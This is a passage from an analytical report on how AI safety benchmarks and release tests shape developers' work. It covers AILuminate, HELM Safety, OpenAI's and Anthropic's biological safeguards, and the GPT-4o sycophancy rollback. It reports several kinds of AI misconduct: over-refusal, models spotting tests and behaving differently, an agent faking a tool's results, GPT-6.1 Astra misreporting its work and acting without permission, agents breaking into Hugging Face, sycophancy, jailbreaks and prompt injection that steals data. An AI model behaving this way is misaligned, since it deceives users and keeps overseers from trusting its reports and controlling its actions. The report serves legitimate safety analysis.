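| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times | More than 720 |

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 systems, all built on models from 2024. Four earned Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Mistral Large earned Fair by itself and Good with an output filter, so a developer can raise a system's grade by adding a safeguard, without retraining the model.

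Developers get no advance access to the official prompts or to the models that judge the answers, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). A carmaker, by contrast, knows the exact speed, barrier and dummy used in a crash test. The secrecy limits tuning to the test but doesn't rule it out. A developer could train its model to add a disclaimer to all financial advice, which would satisfy the rule without improving the advice.

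MLCommons acknowledges that the prompts are artificial and the scores uncertain. The benchmark also leaves out hazards that appear only in longer conversations, such as bias. A separate jailbreak benchmark, still a draft, uses prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Nearly every system scored lower under these attacks, some by a full grade or more, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). MLCommons doesn't name the models in the draft results, so they put little pressure on any particular developer.

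### What 210 benchmarks measure

AILuminate's focus on hazards that its designers could list in advance is typical. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review first released in January, examined 210 safety benchmarks. They coded by hand which risks each one covers, how it turns results into a score, and how it connects the score to harm in the real world. They sorted the risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them:

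| Kind of risk | Example of a test | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known and understood | Fixed prompts that check for bias | 170 |
| Expected but not yet understood | Automated searches for new ways past safeguards | 33 |
| Documented in other research but overlooked | Data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Unforeseen | Several models interacting, to see what emerges | 2 |

The number in the last row is low partly because a benchmark needs a scoring rule, and it is hard to write one for a danger that nobody has thought of. NHTSA likewise adds a feature to its car ratings only when it has an objective test for it. The imbalance would be a serious problem if developers looked only for what benchmarks measure, but the review can't show that benchmarks crowd out other safety work because it counts only tests.

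It also gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as a popular one. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends, not precise measurements.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 test only single exchanges. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that a user can spread a harmful goal over several harmless-looking messages. A developer could therefore do well on most benchmarks without fixing this weakness.

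A set of 166 benchmarks, many of them already counted above, relies mainly on pass or fail rates, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Refusal rates also don't measure how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. They apply this method to an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. Two of their printed results don't match their formula, so the last column here is recalculated from their inputs.

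| Category | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real requests | Harmful answers per 100,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

Per 100,000 requests, raising the refusal rate by one percentage point would prevent about 59 harmful answers involving sexual content and 0.5 involving self-harm. Both improvements would raise the score by the same amount on a benchmark with equal numbers of prompts in each category, so the easiest way to raise a score may not be the best way to protect people. The larger figure doesn't mean developers should start with sexual content, since one answer that encourages a suicide may do more harm than hundreds of explicit stories. The calculation also assumes that models fail on real requests as often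 as on test prompts.

### Five people who build benchmarks

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026, for about an hour each. Four worked in industry and one in academia. The developers thought safety benchmarks should guide progress and let people compare models, but they often didn't know whether anyone used theirs. One had put his benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference. He never found out whether model developers had adopted it, so he lost the incentive to keep improving it.

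The participants in industry said they didn't use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. They relied instead on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. One participant described these internal tests as constantly adapting. Another suspected that companies publicise safety benchmarks partly for public relations.

Five interviews can't show how common this is. Even if the five had been chosen at random and had agreed on everything, up to about 45 percent of benchmark developers could have had a different experience, since five random picks would miss a group that size about 5 percent of the time. The sample wasn't random, because Li and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and social media. People who build benchmarks may also not know what the people who train a company's models pay attention to. The interviews do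 establish that some benchmarks get no feedback from the companies they were meant to influence, and they suggest why such benchmarks then go out of date.

### What developers report, and whether scores rose

Developers' published results also suggest that public safety benchmarks have limited influence. Stanford HAI checked whether developers had reported results for seven leading models from 2025 on nine public benchmarks for safety, fairness and factual accuracy. For most pairs of model and benchmark, they had not. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, a security benchmark. Almost all the developers reported results on the same few tests of general capability, so they can agree on shared tests when they want their models to be compared.

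A developer with an empty entry may still have run the benchmark without publishing the result. Stanford HAI also notes that developers run internal evaluations, which they rarely publish in a comparable form. AILuminate wasn't among the nine.

Outside testers now publish scores without waiting for developers to do so. Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. In November 2026 it reported that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 percent chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 percent chance against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. It also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which refusal tests don't measure. Current results for named models could put more pressure on a developer than AILuminate's grades for models from 2024,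 but it is too early to see a response.

HELM Safety, a suite that averages five older benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1, provides the best available record of scores over time. According to Stanford HAI's figures, the lowest score rose from 0.63 among models from 2024 to 0.84 among models from 2025, while the highest was 0.98 in both years. One would expect this pattern if the test influenced developers.

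But the two groups include different developers, so the testers' choice of models may explain some of the change. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.98, although it came out five months before HELM Safety. Its developer, Anthropic, might have trained it with the suite's older component benchmarks in mind, or worked on refusals for its own reasons. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, says that benchmarks can influence research priorities and investment, but it doesn't measure the effect.

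Public anger can make a developer respond quickly. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok praised Hitler after its developer, xAI, relaxed its safety filters. Stanford HAI reports that xAI removed the posts and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies after a backlash. A developer that wants to avoid such a scandal has a reason to improve refusals even without a published benchmark.

The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near misses, lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. Safety scores rose over the same period. These figures don't show whether higher scores reduce harm, because AI use also grew and many incidents involve scams or fake videos that a chatbot refusal test doesn't cover.

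### Refusing harmless requests

A test that counts only harmful answers doesn't penalize a model for refusing harmless requests. A model that refused every request would never break AILuminate's rules, so it would earn Excellent. Less extreme over-refusal is a real risk, since a model trained to avoid anything that sounds dangerous may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. In the multitask model, *k* would then be positive, because work on refusing harmful requests makes it harder to answer harmless ones.

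Some test suites now measure both whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it answers harmless ones. HELM Safety includes XSTest, which checks for this trade-off. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the refusal rate for harmful requests with the answer rate for harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, and gives the refusal rate more weight. The table gives it twice the weight, which is an assumption and may not match the index's actual weighting.

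| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 |
| Balanced | 95% | 90% | 93 |
| Balanced model after stricter training | 99% | 75% | 91 |

A test that scored only refusals would rank the balanced model last, but the combined score ranks it first, so its developer has a reason not to train it to refuse more often.

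These tests show that evaluators worry about excessive refusals, but not that benchmarks caused those refusals. The best evidence would come from testing the same model on harmless requests before and after its developer trained it to do better on a refusal benchmark. HELM Safety and the Artificial Analysis index only compare finished models. Developers also had other reasons to make models cautious, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity.

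Experiments elsewhere in AI make the trade-off plausible. Stanford HAI reports that training techniques meant to improve one property, such as safety or privacy, have consistently made others worse. In an experiment by Kemmerzell and Schreiner, a privacy technique reduced the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 33 percentage points. Image classifiers are very different from chatbots, though, so this result is little help in estimating the size of any effect on refusals.

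### When a better model gets a better safety score

A model's safety score can also rise without any extra safety work. In 2024, Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety. They combined each model's results on tests of general ability into one capability score, then measured how closely safety scores correlated with capability scores across models. When the correlation is near 1, more capable models almost always score as safer, so a developer can climb the safety ranking just by building a more capable model. A correlation near 0 means the benchmark measures something that general progress doesn't improve. Many of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated strongly with capability.

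With a correlation of 0.8, capability would statistically account for 64 percent of the variation in safety scores. This wouldn't prove that safety work contributed only the other 36 percent, because the richest companies may spend the most on both capability and safety, which would produce a correlation even if each needed separate work. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a rising safety score as evidence that a developer changed its priorities.

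The models in that study are now several generations old. A newer analysis looks at how safety benchmarks relate to each other, not to capability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined eight benchmarks across 192 models. Item response theory is a statistical method from exam design. It estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. In a common version, the chance that a model answers safely is:

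P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here *θ* is the model's level of the trait being measured, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates models. With a = 2 and b = 0, a model at θ = 0 answers safely half the time and one at θ = 1 does so 88 percent of the time. Models at θ = 3 and θ = 4 both answer safely more than 99.7 percent of the time, so the question barely distinguishes them. Similarly, a benchmark barely distinguishes models when most of them score near the top.

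Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors explain most of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score. A developer that reports good results on five refusal benchmarks may therefore have shown little more than it would have with one. Training for one refusal test may improve results on the others, but there is less reason to expect it to make a model more truthful.

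### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a car in a crash test, a language model can sometimes recognise a test from the wording or setting of a prompt and behave differently from how it would with a real user. According to *AI safety*, from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. A developer could produce this difference by accident, through training that rewards good behaviour on test-like prompts.

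Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2 percent of harmful requests in real use. If it recognises 80 percent of the test prompts and answers them all safely, its measured rate falls to 0.4 percent. In the AILuminate example, its grade would rise from Good to Very Good, with no benefit to users.

Keeping the prompts secret doesn't prevent this, because the model only has to recognise the style of a test, not a particular question. Artificial prompts may make that easier. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their method can detect crude cases of a model deliberately underperforming on a test. A model that behaves well throughout a test and worse afterwards would probably be harder to catch, since its test answers might look normal.

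### Weaker incentives than car ratings

Car buyers see star ratings in advertisements and showrooms, whereas public AI safety scores mostly reach researchers and technical staff. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a plan for a simple risk label for non-specialists and for companies that buy AI systems. The programme would also offer developers practice tests to use when tuning their models before the official test. Its backers include Google and Microsoft, which make some of the models that AILuminate grades.

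A safety label would help only if buyers wanted what it measured. A bank that gives customers a chatbot has good reason to avoid harmful answers because it will be blamed for them. An individual user may see refusals mainly as a nuisance, and a weapon or a fraud usually endangers someone else. Pedestrian protection had the same problem until Euro NCAP counted it toward a car's star rating, but AI has no widely used overall score that combines safety with what buyers already want.

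A poor AI safety score also does little harm to a developer. A Fair grade from AILuminate carries no automatic penalty, whereas a car with a weak rear-seat result loses its IIHS award, and a car with fewer than five stars lost its place in BHP's mining fleet. One of Li and colleagues' participants complained that bad scores have no clear consequences. Some developers set internal thresholds for release, but they choose the tests.

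AI benchmarks also go out of date much faster than crash tests. It took about 18 years for virtually all new cars to earn the top rating in IIHS's original frontal test, while the best models scored close to the maximum on HELM Safety from the start. Published prompts can end up in the training data of later models, which makes high scores easier to get and less informative. One of the five benchmark developers interviewed deals with this by estimating an expiry date for each dataset he publishes and regularly updating his benchmark. The other four had never updated theirs and had no plans to.

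## AI release tests for biological misuse, and the late tests for sycophancy

A bad score on a public benchmark carries no automatic penalty, but an AI developer can promise in advance to act on the results of its own tests. In July 2025, OpenAI released a model with several layers of safeguards against biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make one. In April 2025, it had released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrawn it within days because it made the model agree excessively with users. OpenAI had release tests for biological danger but none for this behavior, which is called sycophancy.

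### How a test result can require a safeguard

A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy for models that may become capable of causing severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets capability thresholds for particular risks. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field.

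Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it has set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs the scores against other evidence and can request slower checks, such as trials with outside experts. If the model is rated High, OpenAI's policy bars its release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

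Release tests for biological misuse measure what a model can do, using a version that almost never refuses. Unlike on a refusal benchmark, training the model to refuse doesn't change the result. A high score also means extra work for the developer, so while a carmaker wants its car to do well in a crash test, an AI developer might be tempted not to look very hard for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's policy partly allows for this by treating each result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

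The procedure applies only to risks that meet five criteria. The harm must be plausible, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Finally, OpenAI must be able to measure how close a model comes to enabling the harm, so a danger that nobody can measure can't get a threshold, however severe it is.

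In April 2025, three areas met OpenAI's definition of severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because it did not meet that definition. Sycophancy probably would not have met it either, because it does harm one conversation at a time.

### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

In June 2025, OpenAI forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that upcoming models would reach the High threshold. The company's head of safety systems expected some successors to its o3 reasoning model to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

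The first model to get the High label was ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the tests behind the decision:

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | No better than earlier models | Above the human average of 40% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols, 108 questions | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
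| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | Between the two human scores | 63% for a strong PhD scientist, 80% for experts' consensus |
| Ten hard questions that require searching the literature | 4 correct | 1.5 correct for o3 |

Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes, mainly for people who already had laboratory experience. But it gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

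OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It argued that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together carry a model across. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside analysis, points out that the agent performed much like o3, which OpenAI had placed below the threshold. So no jump in scores forced the decision. The tests showed that the agent was near the threshold, and OpenAI's leaders chose to act as if it had crossed it.

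OpenAI had also begun building safeguards earlier. Initial versions were already running on o3, and the framework requires OpenAI to start such work when a model merely seems likely to cross a threshold. *Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, praised the High classification as precautionary. In August, OpenAI also classified the reasoning version of its next major model, GPT-5, as High.

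### What the biological safeguards do

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse requests for help with weapons and to answer only in general terms when the biology could be used for either medicine or an attack. A separate, fast AI model then checks whether the conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model blocks any content it judges dangerous. OpenAI also bans users who seek help with weapons, and in extreme cases may report them to the police.

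OpenAI's test results for each layer allow a rough estimate of how well they work together. On difficult prompts from specialists who were trying to break the safeguards, the trained model gave a safe answer 87.9 percent of the time. The fast checker caught 96 percent of biology content, and the reasoning model caught 83.8 percent of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test. If the layers fail independently, the share of those prompts that gets a dangerous answer through is:

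0.121 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024

That is 2.4 percent, compared with 12.1 percent for the trained model alone. The true figure could be higher, because a prompt that gets past the model may also get past the checkers. It could also be lower, because OpenAI filled the reasoning model's test with cases that an older version had missed.

Because of this caution, about 35 percent of the content that the reasoning model flagged in that hard test was harmless. People who work on vaccines are among those most likely to be blocked, and OpenAI planned a less restricted version for vetted researchers.

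Sixteen specialists with relevant PhDs attacked early versions of the whole system. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the answer. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing but thought the system resisted biological misuse better than comparable models it had tried.

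### Two Claude models under different safeguards

Anthropic had taken a similar step two months before OpenAI. Its Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 is for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started to prepare the ASL-3 safeguards even though its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

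In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to launch under ASL-3, although Anthropic had not determined that it needed this level of protection. The company's policy requires the stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company hasn't yet established that the model is far enough below it. This reverses the usual burden of proof, as if a crash-test programme had to mark down every car whose protection it had not been able to confirm.

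The safeguards include separate AI models that scan questions and answers in real time, and more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. Because a model's files are very large, a thief would need a long time to extract them at that speed, which would give Anthropic more time to notice.

Anthropic released another model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older ASL-2 safeguards, according to the system card for both models. The company was presumably just as worried about biological weapons when it released Sonnet 4 as when it released Opus 4, so its assessment of each model must have influenced its decision to give only Opus 4 the stronger protection. The extra checks make a model more expensive to run, which gives a developer a reason to use them only where its policy requires them.

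Anthropic writes that the ASL-3 safeguards on the model's answers do not aim to address problems unrelated to these weapons, so they are unlikely to have much effect on whether a model flatters its users.

### The GPT-4o update and its missing test

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and why the company's checks missed it.

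Part of the cause was probably how OpenAI trained the update. During this stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

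A small example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Let *P* be an answer's score on the main signal, *U* its score with users, and *w* the weight of the main signal:

reward = wP + (1 − w)U

Suppose a candid answer has P = 0.8 and U = 0.5, and a flattering one has P = 0.6 and U = 0.9. If P has weight w = 0.8 and U has the remaining 0.2, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If w = 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The preference flips when w falls below two-thirds, so a modest change in weights can reverse what the model learns.

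Before the launch, OpenAI checked the update in four ways:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness gave good results.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, focused mostly on harm by malicious users.
- In-house experts tried the model by hand, and some thought it "felt" slightly off.
- A small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions, and seemed to like it.

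OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were also working on emotional reliance, in which a user becomes unhealthily attached to the chatbot. But none of that work had become a release test. When good test results conflicted with the unease of a few testers, the company launched because users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison likewise wrote that the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers (Willison, 2025).

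User approval, not the biological tests, seems to have crowded out work on candour. OpenAI both trained on user approval and relied on it when deciding to launch. There is no sign that the company moved people from sycophancy to weapons risks. In the multitask model, *k* is positive for approval and candour because an answer that pleases the user is often less honest.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give hands-on testers more say. It also committed to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI had also promised changes to training. This work began after users had shown within a weekend that the model was misbehaving, and no existing test prompted it.

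### Suicide, delusions and emotional reliance

OpenAI's next set of tests allows a closer comparison than the one between flattery and biological weapons, because the risks being compared all involve vulnerable people talking to the same model. By 2025, the company had long tested how its models respond to people at risk of suicide or self-harm, but it had no standard test for conversations with people who showed signs of psychosis or mania, or who were becoming emotionally dependent on ChatGPT.

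In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that both missing areas would join its standard safety tests. More than 170 clinicians had helped with the work. OpenAI used new sets of over 1,000 difficult conversations in each area to compare the August version of GPT-5 with the one it deployed on October 3:

| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis, mania and similar | Emotional reliance |
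| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the standard tests before October? | Yes | No | No |
| Good answers, August model | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| Good answers, October model | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| Fall in bad answers on the test | 61% | 89% | 94% |
| Estimated fall in bad answers in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |

The August model did far better in the area that OpenAI had been testing. Years of work on suicide evidently had not taught its models to respond well to delusions, even though the two kinds of crisis seem closely related. Once OpenAI measured all three areas, the gap disappeared within two months.

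The gap in August may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI chose conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it might have found such cases more easily in areas where nobody had looked before. The standard response to talk of suicide, such as giving a crisis line number, is also clearer than the one for a false belief.

The improvement in the new areas may also be smaller than it looks. Bad answers about suicide fell by roughly as much in real use as on the test, but for psychosis and emotional reliance, the test results improved much more than real conversations did. Some tuning to the test could explain this, but so could the many easier cases in real conversations, and OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure.

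Clinicians saw a smaller change still. They judged that the October model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the area. Yet OpenAI had already reported in August that GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If that figure and the later 65 percent fall in real use measured the same thing, the total improvement over GPT-4o would be about 74 percent:

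1 − 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.74

The clinicians' figure for mental health was 39 percent. They rated difficult conversations rather than typical ones, and agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so the two numbers needn't match. But their ratings are a reason not to treat the rise from 27 to 92 percent as the size of the benefit to users.

The August improvement also shows that OpenAI was working on these problems before it made the tests standard. Its five-step method starts by defining a problem and measuring it, then moves on to fixing it. The company was therefore already concerned about the problem when it developed the test, which was part of the fix.

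There is no sign that the new work displaced safety work in the older test areas. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores in 11 existing categories of harmful content, such as hate, extremism and sexual exploitation. The average score rose from 0.81 to 0.86, and only the extremism score fell, from 0.933 to 0.925. OpenAI deployed the model even though factual accuracy got slightly worse, with the share of wrong answers on a test of short questions rising from 49 to 52 percent.

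OpenAI's GPT-5.1 system card confirms that both new tests soon became part of the safety review before a launch. That gives the company's developers a lasting reason to keep the scores up. But the October announcement set no minimum score, so these tests have less influence on a release decision than the biological threshold does.

### Whether the worse danger simply came first

A rival explanation is that OpenAI dealt with biological weapons first because they could kill far more people than sycophancy could. If so, concern about the danger led to both the tests and the safeguards, and the tests themselves had little effect. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without strong safeguards. The early safeguards on o3 also fit this explanation, since no test result required them.

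Sycophancy does milder harm than biological misuse but reaches many more people, so severity alone is not a complete guide to priorities. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment. With the 500 million weekly users it reported at the time of the GPT-4o update, that is about 350,000 and 750,000 people a week. Most of them are probably not harmed by ChatGPT, but a company that ranked risks by expected harm would have had some reason to test for these problems before 2025.

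A comparison of several dangers helps to separate severity from testing. The table shows how OpenAI handled each one in the spring of 2025:

| Danger | Severe by OpenAI's definition? | Release test | Could the result stop a launch? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Ability and refusals | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Refusals | Not through a capability threshold |
| Suicide and self-harm | No | Quality of answers | Probably |
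| Deception by the model | Only indirectly | Some tests | Not directly |
| Sycophancy | No | None | No |

Nuclear weapons are at least as destructive as biological ones, yet OpenAI's framework sets no capability threshold for them. One reason is that much of the knowledge is classified, so the company can't fully study what a model would add. This suggests that thresholds depend partly on whether a danger can be tested for, not just on how severe it is. However, a nuclear weapon also requires material that is very hard to get, so a chatbot's advice is less likely to be decisive. Even without a threshold, OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for help with nuclear weapons.

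Comparing suicide with psychosis provides better evidence because the two are much closer in severity. OpenAI itself considered psychosis and mania to be emergencies with very serious symptoms. It had tested for suicide risk for years but not for psychosis, and its protections for suicide were much stronger. Concern about suicide may still have come before the tests, since suicide is the more familiar danger and more likely to lead to a lawsuit.

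Developers also build safeguards that no threshold requires. ChatGPT agent reads web pages, and an attacker can hide instructions in a page that tell the agent to send out a user's private data. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for this kind of attack. OpenAI still added filters, made the agent ask permission before important steps, and turned off ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Few people would connect an agent to their email if any website could take control of it, so customer demand is enough to explain these safeguards.

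A test can reveal a weakness without delaying a launch. OpenAI's agent refused 89 percent of risky financial requests, such as account transfers, compared with 98 percent for an earlier agent based on o3. It resisted one type of data theft in 67 percent of test cases, down from 75 percent. OpenAI released it anyway and relied on the other safeguards to make up for the weaker results.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore seem to have chosen which dangers to write thresholds for according to how much concern those dangers raised. The thresholds then affected which models got the safeguards and made it harder to launch a model without them. This is a smaller role than deciding which safeguards get built first, but it matters most when a company is in a hurry to release a product.

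### Alignment tests and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

When OpenAI explained the GPT-4o episode in May 2025, it said that its tests for deception were mainly for tracking progress and did not directly block launches. That July, outside biologists testing ChatGPT agent saw it fail to install a protein-design tool, write substitute programs, and present their output as the tool's real results. OpenAI reported the incident in the system card as an observation from a biology test and went ahead with the launch.

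Deception did stop a launch in September 2026, when OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, but it did poorly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want from it. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

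OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready and more capable than the one it was selling, which is the strongest evidence that such tests can override commercial interest. The company also kept the promise it made after the GPT-4o episode to treat deception as a reason to block a launch.

OpenAI had also had a real accident. In July 2026, its agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, cites that incident as a sign of growing risk, along with early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, the level above High. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and tightened its alignment thresholds. The tests let OpenAI see that GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse, and the accident had probably made the company less willing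 to overlook the result.

OpenAI was still changing its alignment tests. The system card for GPT-6 Astra already included a set of them, and on September 22, six days before the news about GPT-6.1, OpenAI noted that it had updated some. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment testing among the steps for internal deployment, when the company's own staff use a model. OpenAI controls these tests itself, yet in this case it still gave up a product.

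Laws now back some of these policies. In May 2025, a critical essay, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, still described the companies' plans as voluntary and noted that the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "systemic" risks under the European Union's AI Act and catastrophic risks under a California law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped three months earlier. Ordinary flattery may not count, since the code concerns large-scale manipulation.

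OpenAI alone appears to have made the decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for it but objects that a private firm should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The GPT-4o update supports the objection, because OpenAI also chose the tests for that update and made the decision itself to launch it despite its testers' doubts.
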